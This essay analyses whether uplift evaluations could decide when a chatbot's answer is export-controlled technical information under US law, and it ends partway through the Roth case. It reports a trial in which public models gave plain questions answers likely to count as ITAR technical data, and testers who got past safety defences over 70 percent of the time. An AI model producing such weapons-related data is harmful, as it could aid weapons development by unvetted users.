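# Could biosecurity uplift evaluations define when an AI model's output is controlled technical information?

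## Export controls on information, and what an uplift evaluation is

United States export control law requires government permission before anyone sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad or shares them with foreign nationals. The controlled information includes how to produce or handle pathogens and toxins that could serve as weapons. The rules were developed for shipments, documents and conversations, in which a known sender passes something to a known recipient. AI models now write technical text on request for anyone with an account, and how the rules apply to that text is unsettled.

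Suppose a user asks an American company's chatbot about one stage in producing a toxin on a US control list, and the chatbot gives a detailed answer. The company later finds the exchange in its logs and has to decide whether the answer needed a licence. It may not have needed one if the user was a Canadian in Canada, but it may have if the user was a South African living in the United States. If the user was a Russian in Russia, the law may have forbidden the transfer altogether. The three nationalities come from Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, which adds that users can lie about who and where they are, and that an expert usually needs hours to classify a piece of technical information.

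The person reading the log also has to judge whether the text is information the law controls or something any student could find in a library. Biosecurity researchers already run experiments that measure how much an AI model improves people's performance on biological tasks. Perhaps a similar measurement could settle the question, so that an answer's legal status would depend on how much it helps.

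### How export control reaches information

The United States has two main export control regimes. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military applications. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items. Each regime has a control list that identifies items by their technical characteristics. The EAR uses the Commerce Control List, and the ITAR uses the US Munitions List. An exporter may need a licence from the relevant agency before sending a listed item abroad.

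Both regimes control information as well as physical items. The EAR calls controlled information about developing, producing or using a listed item "technology", and the ITAR calls controlled information about a military item "technical data". The phrase "controlled technical information" covers both. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of proprietary information about producing Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain or the toxin ricin, which the EAR controls. The ITAR covers a narrower and more alarming category of biological agents, those specifically designed or modified for military purposes, along with information about them. Both regimes mostly exclude published information and ordinary academic research. An AI model blurs the line between published and controlled information because it can repeat a published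 page word for word or combine a dozen of them into something nobody has published.

Sharing information within the United States can count as an export. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, revealing technology to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. (A foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a refugee under US protection.) Revealing technology is called a "release", and it can happen through a written exchange, a conversation or a look at the equipment. In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, an American shares prompts containing controlled biological information with a Canadian colleague in the same Manhattan office, and the law treats this as an export to Canada.

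Whether the American needed a licence is a separate question, because an item can be "subject to" the EAR without requiring one. Canada belongs to the Australia Group, 43 countries that coordinate their controls on chemical and biological weapons materials, and certain biological technology can go to members without a licence. The Manhattan conversation may therefore be lawful under the EAR. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that it would almost certainly need authorisation under the ITAR, because the ITAR's exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude information about biological agents. A first authorisation from either agency can take a month or more.

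Compliance officers handle this by asking a fixed set of questions. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies*, a guide for the national laboratory's staff, reduces them to four: who will receive the item, what it is, where it is going, and what it will be used for. An uplift measurement could only help answer the second. Even with a perfect measurement, the company in the opening example would still need to know whether its user was Canadian or Russian.

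### What an uplift evaluation measures

In an uplift evaluation, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task. One group has an AI model, while the other has only an ordinary resource, usually the internet, as the baseline. The uplift is how much better the group with the model does.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a very small uplift evaluation. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology lab attempted a three-day exercise in routine genetic engineering with harmless materials. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model. Researchers cannot responsibly ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a proxy task, which is a safe task that draws on similar skills. Three of the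 five people with the model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it, but the study was too small to show that the difference was more than luck. A much larger trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), used the same basic design and ran for eight weeks with five laboratory tasks.

A benchmark differs from an uplift study, although news reports and company announcements often treat the two as interchangeable. It scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, with no human participants. The two methods can give quite different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices a set of computer-based biology problems and found that the models working alone often scored higher than the novices who were using them. The novices failed to get the models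 to provide knowledge they had. What reaches the person is surely more relevant to a law about transfers of information to people, but it is also more expensive to measure. A benchmark can be run on every new model, whereas an uplift study requires volunteers, ethics approval and laboratory time. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that nobody could repeat their uplift study for each model release, and suggest using a few large studies to design better benchmarks.

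The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), an attempt to set common standards for such studies, collects the competing usages. The research organisation RAND applies the term to any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK government's AI safety institute used "uplift studies" only for research on how bad actors might use AI to do harm. OpenAI rarely used the word, and when it did, it meant the improvement of one model over an earlier one, which involves no people. Researchers can deal with this by defining the term at the start of a paper, but if a regulation left "uplift" undefined, each company could choose the meaning that suited it.

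### The proposed test

Under this test, an AI model's answer would count as controlled if it raised success on a specified dangerous task by more than a set amount above a specified baseline.

Let *b* be the share of people who complete the task with the baseline resources alone, and *a* the share who complete it when they also have the answer. The answer is controlled when *a* − *b* is greater than a threshold *t*. Suppose 10 in 100 people succeed using the internet, and 25 in 100 succeed using the internet and the answer. The uplift is 15 percentage points, so the answer is controlled with a threshold of 10 points but not with a threshold of 20. Now suppose the comparison group also had a good textbook, and 18 in 100 succeeded. If the group with the answer still reaches only 25, the uplift falls to 7 points, and the same answer is not controlled under either threshold.

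Under present law, whether information is controlled depends on whether it relates in the required way to a listed item, whereas under the proposed test it would depend on how much the information helps the reader. These tests can give different results. A confident but wrong set of instructions might look like controlled technology to an official, even though it would give a reader no uplift. Conversely, a clear explanation of a general laboratory technique might help a beginner enormously, even though the lists do not mention that technique.

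The test has no clear meaning until the task, the people, the baseline and the amount of uplift are specified. *Principles and Guidelines* includes nearly the same items in its template for reporting a scientific trial, in which a well-formed claim states the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect and the alternative used for comparison. It suggests that a claim that doesn't fit the template is probably overstated. The template also includes the length of the study, which a legal test might need to specify too, since people who fail at a task in a day may succeed in a month.

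The choice of task depends on whom the law is meant to guard against. Romero-Severson and colleagues contrast a lone, unskilled person who wants to cause a disturbance with someone who wants to poison particular individuals. Success might mean just finishing the procedure for the first, and producing a certain quantity of purified product for the second. The task also has to be hard enough that most of the comparison group can't finish it without the model, or there is little room to detect any effect. The Los Alamos group concluded that their own exercise was too easy for this reason.

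How much an answer helps depends on the reader's skill. A terse expert answer that would save a trained microbiologist weeks may be useless to a novice, who may gain a great deal from basic instruction that the microbiologist would skip. Export control law already treats recipients differently by nationality and location, but it has no category for skill.

The internet was a natural baseline when AI models were new. It is a less obvious choice now that search engines include AI models and foreign companies offer their own, which raises the question of whether the comparison group should have access to a rival model. The EAR provides a loose precedent by letting BIS relax a control when foreign suppliers offer a comparable item. An article in Just Security urges the government to apply the same reasoning to AI and consider what non-US models can already produce. What those models can produce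 is close to a baseline in the experimental sense, although the article does not describe it that way.

Before setting an amount of uplift, a rule would have to choose the unit. Zhang and colleagues report a ratio, finding that novices with a model were about four times as accurate as those without. A ratio and a difference can rank the same answers in opposite orders. An increase from 1 success in 100 to 4 is fourfold but only 3 percentage points, while an increase from 40 to 60 is 1.5-fold but 20 points. Which of these should worry a licensing officer depends on how many people are likely to try.

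### Who has come close to proposing it

Lawyers have worked on whether export controls cover model outputs, and scientists have worked on measuring uplift. An article in Just Security argues that existing legal definitions already cover model outputs, because they depend on the content of the information and not on whether a person or a machine wrote it. The article reports a trial run by the Law Reform Institute, a policy organisation, with an expert who used to classify items for DDTC. Models from four leading US developers each produced information that would likely count as ITAR technical data in at least one category of military item. The expert assessed the outputs by reading them. Nobody built anything to test whether the information was correct, or compared people who had it with people who did not. The article calls for a risk-based approach and for guidance from BIS and DDTC, neither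 of which had issued any when it was published, but it does not suggest uplift as the measure of risk.

The ENFORCE Act, a House bill of May 2024 that never became law, came closer to an uplift test. It would have let the President require export licences for certain AI systems. The text archived in AGORA's *ENFORCE Act* (2024) includes systems capable of "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" to biological weapons, for experts or non-experts. This criterion amounts to uplift, but the bill didn't specify a task, a baseline or how much uplift would count. It also covered whole systems, without distinguishing harmless outputs from dangerous ones. The ACLU (2024), the civil liberties group, objected that this reached much further than the ITAR's "technical data", and that there was no evidence AI appreciably raised the risk above the status quo. The second objection is weaker now that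 trials have measured gains on some biological tasks. The first still applies to any rule that controls a model in order to control what it writes.

On the scientific side, Pannu (2025) told Congress that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation should have the authority to define which biological AI models pose risks to society, and the resources to track general-purpose models with benchmarks and evaluations. This would tie measurement to official decisions, again at the level of the model. Durrani (2026) seems to be the only attempt to link risk scores directly to export categories. It is a hackathon report with a prototype compliance tool for researchers who are unsure which category their work falls under, and it is far from a proposed rule.

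As of early December 2026, no rule or bill appears to make the export status of a single answer depend on measured uplift. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect in November, covers chips and foreign companies' remote use of computing power. A government order to Anthropic in June did put AI models themselves under export control. Read broadly, the order could extend to foreign persons who receive outputs remotely, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), but the control would then depend on access, regardless of how much a given answer helped its reader. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill of December 2026, would require independent testing of AI systems before deployment and ban the most dangerous ones.

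Some of the people who measure uplift might not want their studies used to define what is controlled. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that uplift "is not well defined", and that regulators do not currently face a "go/no-go" decision that requires one unambiguous result. They would rather use such studies to learn how and where a model helps people, including which mistakes novices make at the bench. A licensing decision, however, is go/no-go, because the company in the opening example either did or did not need permission before the chatbot replied.

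## What makes a piece of biological information controlled

The company with the chatbot log would start by reading the regulations. The answer in the log could have needed a licence only if it was connected to a listed item in the way they specify and no exclusion covered it.

### Technology under the EAR

BIS defines "technology" in part 772 of the EAR as information "necessary" for developing, producing or using an item, or for related activities such as installing and repairing it. Under a note to the definition, the information can take any form, including a conversation, a formula or something a visitor learns by looking at a machine, so a chatbot's reply easily qualifies as a form of it.

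The word "necessary" alone would cover far too much, including knowledge of sterile technique, which is needed to grow harmless bacteria as well as dangerous ones. The EAR uses a narrower term in its General Technology Note, which applies across the whole Commerce Control List and controls technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item (reproduced in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*). Part 772 limits "required" to the portion of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for the performance, characteristics or functions that put the item on the list.

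BIS illustrates "required" with an imaginary product X, which is listed if it operates at 400 megahertz or more. Production technologies A, B and C get a manufacturer to 399 megahertz, and adding D and E gets it to 400. Technology is "required" if it accounts for the difference between a listed product and a similar unlisted one, so only D and E qualify. The manufacturer also uses A, B and C to make the listed version, but they would work equally well for the unlisted one. D and E stay "required" even if other products use them too.

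The phrase "peculiarly responsible" also appears in the EAR's definition of "specially designed" equipment, which BIS illustrates with a garage door opener. The opener sends a coded signal that triggers an action at a distance, so someone could use it to set off an explosive charge. But it isn't specially designed for that purpose, because its range and coding only suit a garage door. A device that qualifies has "a direct and proximate causal relationship that is central or special" to the listed function. By analogy, a laboratory method isn't "required" for making a toxin just because a toxin maker could use it.

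"Use" matters less for pathogens than "development" and "production". In archived BIS guidance, the *Deemed Exports FAQs*, information counts as "use" technology only if it covers all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. The drafters clearly had machines in mind, since terms like "overhaul" don't apply to a virus. The entry for pathogen technology, 1E001, covers only development and production. A reprint of the regulations on CustomsMobile gives the same two terms for other materials under that entry.

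### The listed pathogens and toxins

Export control lists usually identify biological items by name. Entry 1C351 of the Commerce Control List covers human and animal pathogens and toxins. The current text in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, has 59 lines for viruses, 22 for bacteria, 22 for toxins and two for fungi. They include the smallpox virus, the rabies virus and the strains of *E. coli* behind some outbreaks of food poisoning. Hospitals and veterinary laboratories routinely handle several of the listed agents.

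The entry covers isolated live cultures and extracted toxins. It doesn't cover vaccines, or toxins still in their source, such as the ricin in castor beans. It has no minimum quantity and includes attenuated strains, so it covers some material that domestic biosafety rules don't.

Most of the names come from the Australia Group's common list. When the group's members agreed to control neosaxitoxin, a shellfish poison, BIS gave the toxin its own entry (*Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions*, Federal Register, 2024). Once a toxin is listed, the information required to produce it is controlled automatically, without anyone having to show that a particular document would help someone poison people.

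Few of these lines contain a technical parameter like product X's 400 megahertz. Where an entry has none, a note in part 772 substitutes the dictionary definition of the item. For Nipah virus, the listed characteristic is then presumably just being Nipah virus, and the "required" technology is whatever is peculiar to producing that virus as opposed to an unlisted one. BIS gives the example of a military aircraft, where the control covers any technology peculiar to making an aircraft for military use, "regardless of significance". A rule based on uplift would differ, because coverage would depend entirely on how significant the technology is.

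Bird flu is an exception to the practice of listing pathogens by name. A strain is classed as highly pathogenic, and is therefore listed, if it kills at least 75 percent of infected young chickens in a laboratory test or exceeds a set score on a related index. Export control lists can evidently use a test with a numerical threshold, at least when the test is standardised and measures a property of the organism itself.

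A companion entry, 1C353, covers genetic material from the listed organisms. For bacteria and fungi, it covers only genes that are a significant hazard in themselves or that could "endow or enhance pathogenicity", meaning that inserting the gene would probably make the recipient organism more capable of being used to deliberately cause disease. Like uplift, this is a comparison of capability with and without something added, but the capability is a microbe's rather than a person's.

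Until December 2023, these organisms and their technology were in a category that required a licence for every destination. A BIS rule in the Federal Register (2023) then moved most of them, along with their technology, to a less strict category that exempts members of the Australia Group. Ricin and saxitoxin stayed in the stricter category, and 1E001 also refers to those two toxins separately. If the chatbot in the opening example was describing ricin production, the company may have needed a licence even for the Canadian in Canada.

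### Technical data under the ITAR

Section 120.33 of the ITAR, in eCFR's *Technical data*, also uses the word "required". It covers information required at any stage of a defense article's life, from design and production to operation, testing and modification, as well as classified information about such articles and anything under an invention secrecy order. The section doesn't narrow "required" with the phrase "peculiarly responsible" or an example like product X, so an official classifying an answer under the ITAR has more room to judge how closely the information must be connected to the article. The list of activities is also wider than the one in 1E001. Information about operating a biological weapon would be technical data, even if it had nothing to do with producing the agent inside.

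The relevant defense articles are in Category XIV of the Munitions List, which covers chemical and biological agents. The State Department revised this category by a rule in the Federal Register (2016). SIU System's compliance guide, *United States Munitions List (USML) Category XIV Chemicals and Biologicals Listing*, gives the wording for genetically modified agents. That wording concerns modifications that do not occur in nature and are known or reasonably expected to increase certain properties of the agent, such as its persistence in the open.

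The wording on genetic modification depends on the expected properties of the result and does not mention anyone's purpose, although Bloomfield and colleagues summarise the category as agents specifically designed or modified for military purposes. A civilian scientist working on one of these agents could therefore conceivably create a defense article while studying something else. Similarly, if a model proposed the modification, its answer might be technical data even if the user had asked an innocent question.

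The ITAR excludes general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools, colleges and universities. It also excludes basic marketing information and general descriptions of what a defense article does. An explanation of how the immune system recognises a virus is presumably a general principle, but advice on altering a particular agent to evade that recognition presumably is not, even though it applies the same principle. Cases between these two are harder to classify, and a chatbot conversation can move from one to the other within a few replies.

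The EAR has no exclusion with quite the same wording. Much textbook biology is uncontrolled because it isn't "required" for any particular listed organism, and more is uncontrolled because it is published. The EAR also excludes what an academic institution releases by instruction in a catalogue course. A chatbot could give a student the same lesson, but its developer is not an academic institution and would have to rely on one of the other exclusions.

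Exporters normally apply these rules themselves. If they are unsure, they can ask BIS for an official classification or an advisory opinion, or ask DDTC to formally decide whether something falls under the ITAR. Only BIS can determine whether an item is subject to the EAR and what requirements follow, but its classifications do not settle whether the item is subject to the EAR. A company could therefore obtain a BIS classification for a biological technology and still find that it falls under DDTC's jurisdiction. Neither an AI company nor an independent evaluator can issue an official decision, so an uplift result could at most be evidence for one of the agencies to weigh.

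### How "required" differs from uplift

Both ideas depend on a counterfactual. The manufacturer could make only the unlisted version of product X without technologies D and E, and some of the people who completed a task would have failed without the chatbot's answer. The legal test compares two products to identify the information that separates them, whereas an uplift evaluation compares two groups of people.

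Suppose producing a listed organism takes five steps. Four are routine and the same for a harmless relative, while the last is specific to the listed organism. Novices with internet access have a 50% chance of completing each step, and success at one doesn't affect the others. About 3 in 100 would complete all five.

If an answer coaches the novices through the four routine steps and raises their chance of completing each to 80 percent, about 20 in 100 finish, an uplift of 17 percentage points. If a different group of novices gets an answer that explains only the peculiar step, but so well that everyone who reaches it succeeds, about 6 in 100 finish, an uplift of 3 points. With a threshold of 10 points, the proposed test would control the coaching but not the explanation of the peculiar step. The EAR suggests the opposite result, because the coaching corresponds to technologies A, B and C,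 and the peculiar step corresponds to D and E.

The disagreement shrinks if the readers are skilled. Trained microbiologists might manage each routine step 95 percent of the time. If they also have an even chance at the peculiar step, about 41 in 100 finish unaided. An answer that explains the peculiar step raises this to 81 in 100, while coaching on the routine steps can add very little. An uplift evaluation with expert participants would therefore match the present legal definition more closely than one with novices. An evaluation that gave everyone the routine work ready-made and measured success only on the peculiar step would also match it more closely. Either design would be less informative about unskilled attackers, who are the focus of many uplift studies.

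Alternative ways of producing the same thing affect control rules and uplift evaluations differently. If there are two separate routes to a listed toxin, neither is strictly necessary, because a producer could take the other. Officials therefore have to ask what is necessary for a given route, or the existence of a second route would free the first from control. In an uplift evaluation, if the comparison group can already find one route, an answer describing the other may add nothing to their success. Under the control rules, unpublished information about that second route is still "required" for producing the toxin.

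Wrong instructions give no uplift, and they also fall outside the legal definition. They are not necessary for producing anything, and they cannot be peculiarly responsible for a result that nobody gets by following them. It may take an experiment to show that instructions are wrong, so laboratory evidence could have a role even under the existing definition. If people who follow an answer succeed at the peculiar step more often, the answer probably contains correct information about it. Failure is weaker evidence that an answer is wrong, because readers can fail with correct instructions.

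### When generated text counts as public

Information with the right connection to a listed item is still uncontrolled if it is public. Under the EAR, unclassified technology is "published" once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further dissemination. BIS's examples include subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences and websites the public can visit. A manuscript sent to a journal's editors or reviewers also qualifies if the author intends the information to become public on acceptance. The list begins with "such as", so other ways of making information public can count too.

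The ITAR's "public domain" is a narrower category with its own list of channels. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available* reproduces most of them, including newsstands and bookstores, open subscriptions, libraries, patents and a class of discounted mail. NASA's *ITAR Definitions*, an old training slide, gives the last two, which are public release after approval by the relevant government agency and fundamental research at American universities. The list does not include the internet by name, but the University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* counts websites with no access controls.

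The EAR still applies to a publicly posted file for making certain firearms, or their frames or receivers, if the file is ready to load into a computer-controlled machine tool or 3D printer. The rule depends on how little the recipient has left to do, which is about as close as the EAR comes to a test of usefulness. No similar rule exists for biology, where a published protocol is uncontrolled however clear and complete it is.

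Developers train their models largely on public text, and Just Security accepts that many answers qualify as published, but it gives three reasons why others may not. The most important is that a model can combine scattered facts into structured guidance, or extrapolate beyond them, and so produce controlled information that no single source contained. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise think that novel combinations of public data may be newly controlled.

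This argument is persuasive when the model extrapolates. If it proposes a previously undescribed change to a listed organism, earlier publications about the organism do not make the proposal public. A note to the EAR's definition of technology supports this reading. Under the note, modifying an existing item's design creates a new item, and information about the modified design is technology for that new item.

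The argument is weaker when the model only recombines public facts, because arranging them discloses nothing new. The EAR's rule on published information has no special provision for compilations. If arrangement alone could create controlled technology, a graduate student might need a licence to share notes on a dozen published papers with a foreign colleague, which would be odd because the colleague could freely read the papers.

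However, arranging facts can also involve new technical judgement. If three published protocols disagree about a step and the model correctly picks the one that works, that choice may be what a reader could not find. The most natural reading of the EAR is that an answer remains published if it only collects what is in public sources, and is new if it contains a technical claim that they do not. Applying this test to a particular answer would require a literature search, and BIS has not said whether it would use the test.

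An uplift evaluation can provide some evidence of whether an answer goes beyond public information, because its usual baseline is the internet. If skilled readers do no better with the answer than with an open search, it probably added nothing important to what was already public. If they do better, the answer may have contained something new, or it may have gathered published facts so conveniently that people finished in time. New information is potentially controlled, but a collection of published facts, on the argument above, is not. A single uplift figure can't distinguish these cases, so researchers would also need to test whether people with the AI answer still do better than a group given the relevant public documents already collected.

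Just Security's second reason is that not everything in a model's training data qualifies as public under both regimes. It depends on how the information was released, and a fact that counts as published under the EAR may not meet the ITAR's stricter list. In biology, this could affect information that appeared only on an open website, without government approval, but not information that is also in a library book. On the University of Washington's reading, the website information would usually be in the public domain, but a stricter official might disagree. A company would also struggle to apply the distinction, because it often can't tell which training document, if any, an answer came from. The objection is much weaker under the EAR, because BIS lists posting on an open website as an example of publication.

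The remaining reason is that a model writes its answer for one person. Just Security argues that sending individual text to a particular user does not distribute it to the public, even if anyone can open an account. That seems right, and it means that a public chatbot's answers are not automatically published. But a fact that was already public stays public when a model repeats it, so delivery to one person matters only for answers that contain something new.

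An AI company might compare its service to an open subscription, which both regimes recognise. The comparison is weak for new information, because a journal's subscribers can all get the same articles, while a chatbot's answer may not exist until someone asks for it and may differ the next time. If a user then posted the answer on an open website, it would seem to be published under the EAR's definition, so text that might have been controlled when the company sent it could stop being controlled.

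### The Law Reform Institute's test

The Law Reform Institute's trial is the most direct evidence so far that models write controlled technical information. The Institute's staff asked publicly available models from four US developers straightforward questions and did not try to bypass the models' safeguards. A former DDTC expert judged that each model had produced likely ITAR technical data in at least one category.

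Because the questions were so plain, the result probably understates what a determined user could have obtained. Just Security cites research in which professional testers got past models' safety defences more than 70 percent of the time. But "at least one category" is a weak standard, since a model that met it in one category would count the same as a model that met it in all of them. The article describes the exercise as a proof of concept and does not give the number of questions or the share of answers that qualified, so the trial shows that ordinary questions can produce such answers but not how often they do.

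The Institute has not disclosed which categories it tested, because it does not want to offer a guide to getting around the ITAR. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it tested Category XIV. AI companies tend to restrict answers about biological weapons more tightly than answers to most engineering questions, so a result for aircraft or radar might not hold for biological weapons. The trial also covered only the ITAR. Most information about natural pathogens and toxins falls under the EAR, where the expert would have had to apply the "peculiarly responsible" standard and the broader exclusion for published information.

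Nobody built the items, so the expert judged the accuracy of the answers only by reading them. An experienced reader can recognise the kind of detail that export controls cover and catch many errors, but some errors show up only when someone tries to follow the instructions. The article also doesn't explain how the expert established that the information wasn't already in the public domain. Public-domain status could determine whether answers assembled from public text are controlled.

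The Institute also could say no more than "likely", because only DDTC can make the formal decision. The article mentions one expert and doesn't say whether a second expert independently classified the same answers. How often two qualified people would disagree about a model's output is unknown. A company that relied on expert classification would want to know this before judging whether an uplift measurement was less reliable than an expert.

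## Fundamental research and how universities have applied it

University scientists constantly discuss unpublished work with foreign students and colleagues. Nobody classifies each item first, the way the Law Reform Institute's expert classified the models' answers. Such classification is seldom necessary, because both export control regimes exclude most open academic work. Universities call this the fundamental research exclusion. It applies to a whole project, and whether a project qualifies depends mainly on the conditions the researchers have accepted.

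### Directive 189

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring military technology through scientific contacts. According to Physics Today, the government used export control regulations and an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreign nationals attended. Several professional societies protested. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson concluded that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication accounted for little of it.

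President Reagan responded in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It defines fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, which excludes proprietary research and industrial development. Under the directive, the products of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government should classify the work, and each agency should decide whether to do so before it awards the grant.

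The directive therefore left little room for unclassified research that only some people may see. But it still let agencies impose restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which Physics Today called a loophole. Export control rests on statutes, so a university can't answer a charge of illegal export by citing the directive and has to rely on the exclusions in the regulations themselves. The policy has nevertheless lasted. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* describes a 2008 memorandum in which the Defense Department told its agencies to stop restricting access to unclassified fundamental research for security reasons.

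### The two exclusions

The EAR's version is section 734.8. Under its current text, technology that "arises during, or results from, fundamental research" is not subject to the EAR if it is intended to be published. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share broadly. Research doesn't qualify if the researchers have agreed to restrictions that protect commercial secrets or national security. The words "arises during" cover the laboratory discussions and failed experiments that come months before a paper.

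Under an older version of the EAR, work by university scientists, engineers and students would normally count as fundamental research. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001), a handout from an association of research universities, reproduces that text. The current text, which dates from 2016, has no such presumption. Scientists at a university or a company can qualify if they work openly and can fail to qualify if they don't.

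The ITAR's version, which is part of its definition of the public domain, is narrower. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* (2022) limits it to research "at accredited institutions of higher learning in the U.S.", which excludes companies, independent institutes and foreign campuses. Berkeley Lab awards no degrees, but according to its guide, it counts as a university for this purpose because the University of California runs it.

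Universities also disagree about whether the ITAR's exclusion covers unpublished results. The definition begins with information "which is published", and the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* warns that unpublished results may not qualify unless the responsible government agency has approved their release. According to AUECO, the association of university export control officers, the common reading is more generous and places research results outside the ITAR because the definition names fundamental research. A biologist who modifies an agent in a way that Category XIV might cover would want to know which reading DDTC accepts before discussing the work with a foreign student.

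### How a project loses the exclusion

A project usually loses the exclusion because of terms in its paperwork. Berkeley Lab tells its staff that signing a non-disclosure agreement about the research, or letting a sponsor decide which results they may publish, would make the research subject to export control. The University of South Florida's *Export Control Exclusions* also lists citizenship-based restrictions on access as a reason for losing the exclusion. A principal investigator may accept such a restriction just to be helpful. Oregon State University's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* warns that going along with a sponsor's requirements about which nationals may work on a project can destroy the exclusion and expose both the investigator and the university to penalties.

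Some reviews by a sponsor don't have this effect. Under section 734.8, a sponsor may briefly delay a paper to protect patent rights, or check that it doesn't accidentally reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied, but it can't veto a finding it dislikes.

The Congressional Research Service (2004) told Congress that researchers lost the exclusion under both regimes if anyone reviewed their results for sensitive information before publication. BIS is now more lenient and still considers work intended for publication if researchers volunteer for US government review and release the work in line with its outcome. Work that has lost the exclusion can regain it once every restriction has expired or been removed by the parties. But if researchers decide partway through to keep a result confidential, that result becomes subject to the EAR from then on.

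Suppose two laboratories run the same experiment on a listed toxin and get the same results. One has an ordinary federal grant, and the other has a contract that lets a company block publication. An uplift evaluation would give both sets of results the same score, but a foreign student in the first laboratory can read them freely, while a student of the same nationality in the second may need a licence.

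### What a university export office does

A university's export control office often gets involved when a professor wants to accept a contract, hire a foreign researcher or send something abroad. Its staff can settle most cases by checking the award for restrictions on publication or on researchers' nationality. If there are none, they don't have to work out whether the results are "required" for anything on a control list.

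Staff still have other checks to make, because the fundamental research exclusion does not settle who is involved. They work through the four questions in Berkeley Lab's guide as screening, classification and licensing, in that order. For screening, they run names through commercial software that searches restricted-party lists. For a Chinese university, they also consult a public tracker of institutions' links to the military. After classification, they ask whether a licence or an exception applies.

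The office also has to distinguish a project's results from the technology supplied for it. Under a note to section 734.8, the exclusion does not cover controlled technology released to researchers so that they can do their research. If a company lends a laboratory its confidential method for producing a listed toxin, the method remains controlled even if the laboratory plans to publish everything it discovers. A foreign student might therefore be free to discuss the laboratory's findings but not to read the company's method. Berkeley Lab also reminds its staff that tangible deliverables remain subject to export control. Publishing a paper about a virus does not change the controls on a vial of it.

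The exclusion is harder to apply to unpublished know-how. Experienced laboratory workers know many small adjustments that nobody intends to publish in the usual sense. BIS, however, treats technology as intended for publication to the extent that the researchers are "free to publish" it. A technician's trick that emerged during open research therefore seems to qualify even if nobody ever writes it down, though the same trick would not qualify if the technician had learned it under a confidentiality agreement with a previous employer. The exclusion depends on where the technician learned the trick, even though such knowledge could help a novice more than anything in the published paper.

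When a project can't qualify as fundamental research and the university still wants to do it, the export office usually writes a technology control plan. The University of California's guidance calls identifying and safeguarding controlled technology critical elements of compliance, and the plan sets out how one project will do both. It typically lists the controlled items, the people who may have access to them, and the measures that keep everyone else out, such as locked rooms and restricted computer folders. Each member of the project signs it. The plan allows a controlled project to run in a department whose other laboratories may have no restrictions.

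Export controls can still apply to a fully open project. Oregon State tells its researchers that the exclusion for public information does not apply if there is reason to believe the information may be used for weapons of mass destruction. Separately from its rules on which information is controlled, BIS also regulates certain activities by US persons that relate to the proliferation of biological weapons, so a professor who knowingly helped a foreign weapons programme could not rely on having used only fundamental research.

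The advantage of this approach for a university is that an office can decide from a contract on the first day of a project, before there are any results to evaluate. An uplift evaluation needs a finished text and people to test it on. The disadvantage is that the office may never consider how dangerous the results are. A project could produce dangerous results and still qualify as fundamental research, as long as nobody had agreed to keep them secret.

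### *United States v. Roth*

A professor's belief that work is open research does not make it so, as the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Roth* (2011) illustrates. John Reece Roth taught electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee and had published widely on plasma, a gas that conducts electricity. In 2004 the Air Force awarded Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a small Knoxville company, a contract to develop plasma actuators for small military drones. These devices use plasma to control flight. Roth was a minority owner of the company, and his former student Daniel Sherman was one of its principals. The company would design the actuators in Phase I and test them in a wind tunnel and on a non-military aircraft in Phase II.

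An export office could have seen from the paperwork that this was not fundamental research. The contract barred foreign nationals from the project, and the Air Force identified several of the planned reports as export controlled. Roth had signed a subcontract acknowledging the controls. He still proposed to employ two graduate students, Truman Bonds, an American, and Xin Dai, a Chinese national. Sherman objected, and he and Roth agreed that Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it. This arrangement was a rough technology control plan, and it failed when Dai gained access to the project's weekly reports.

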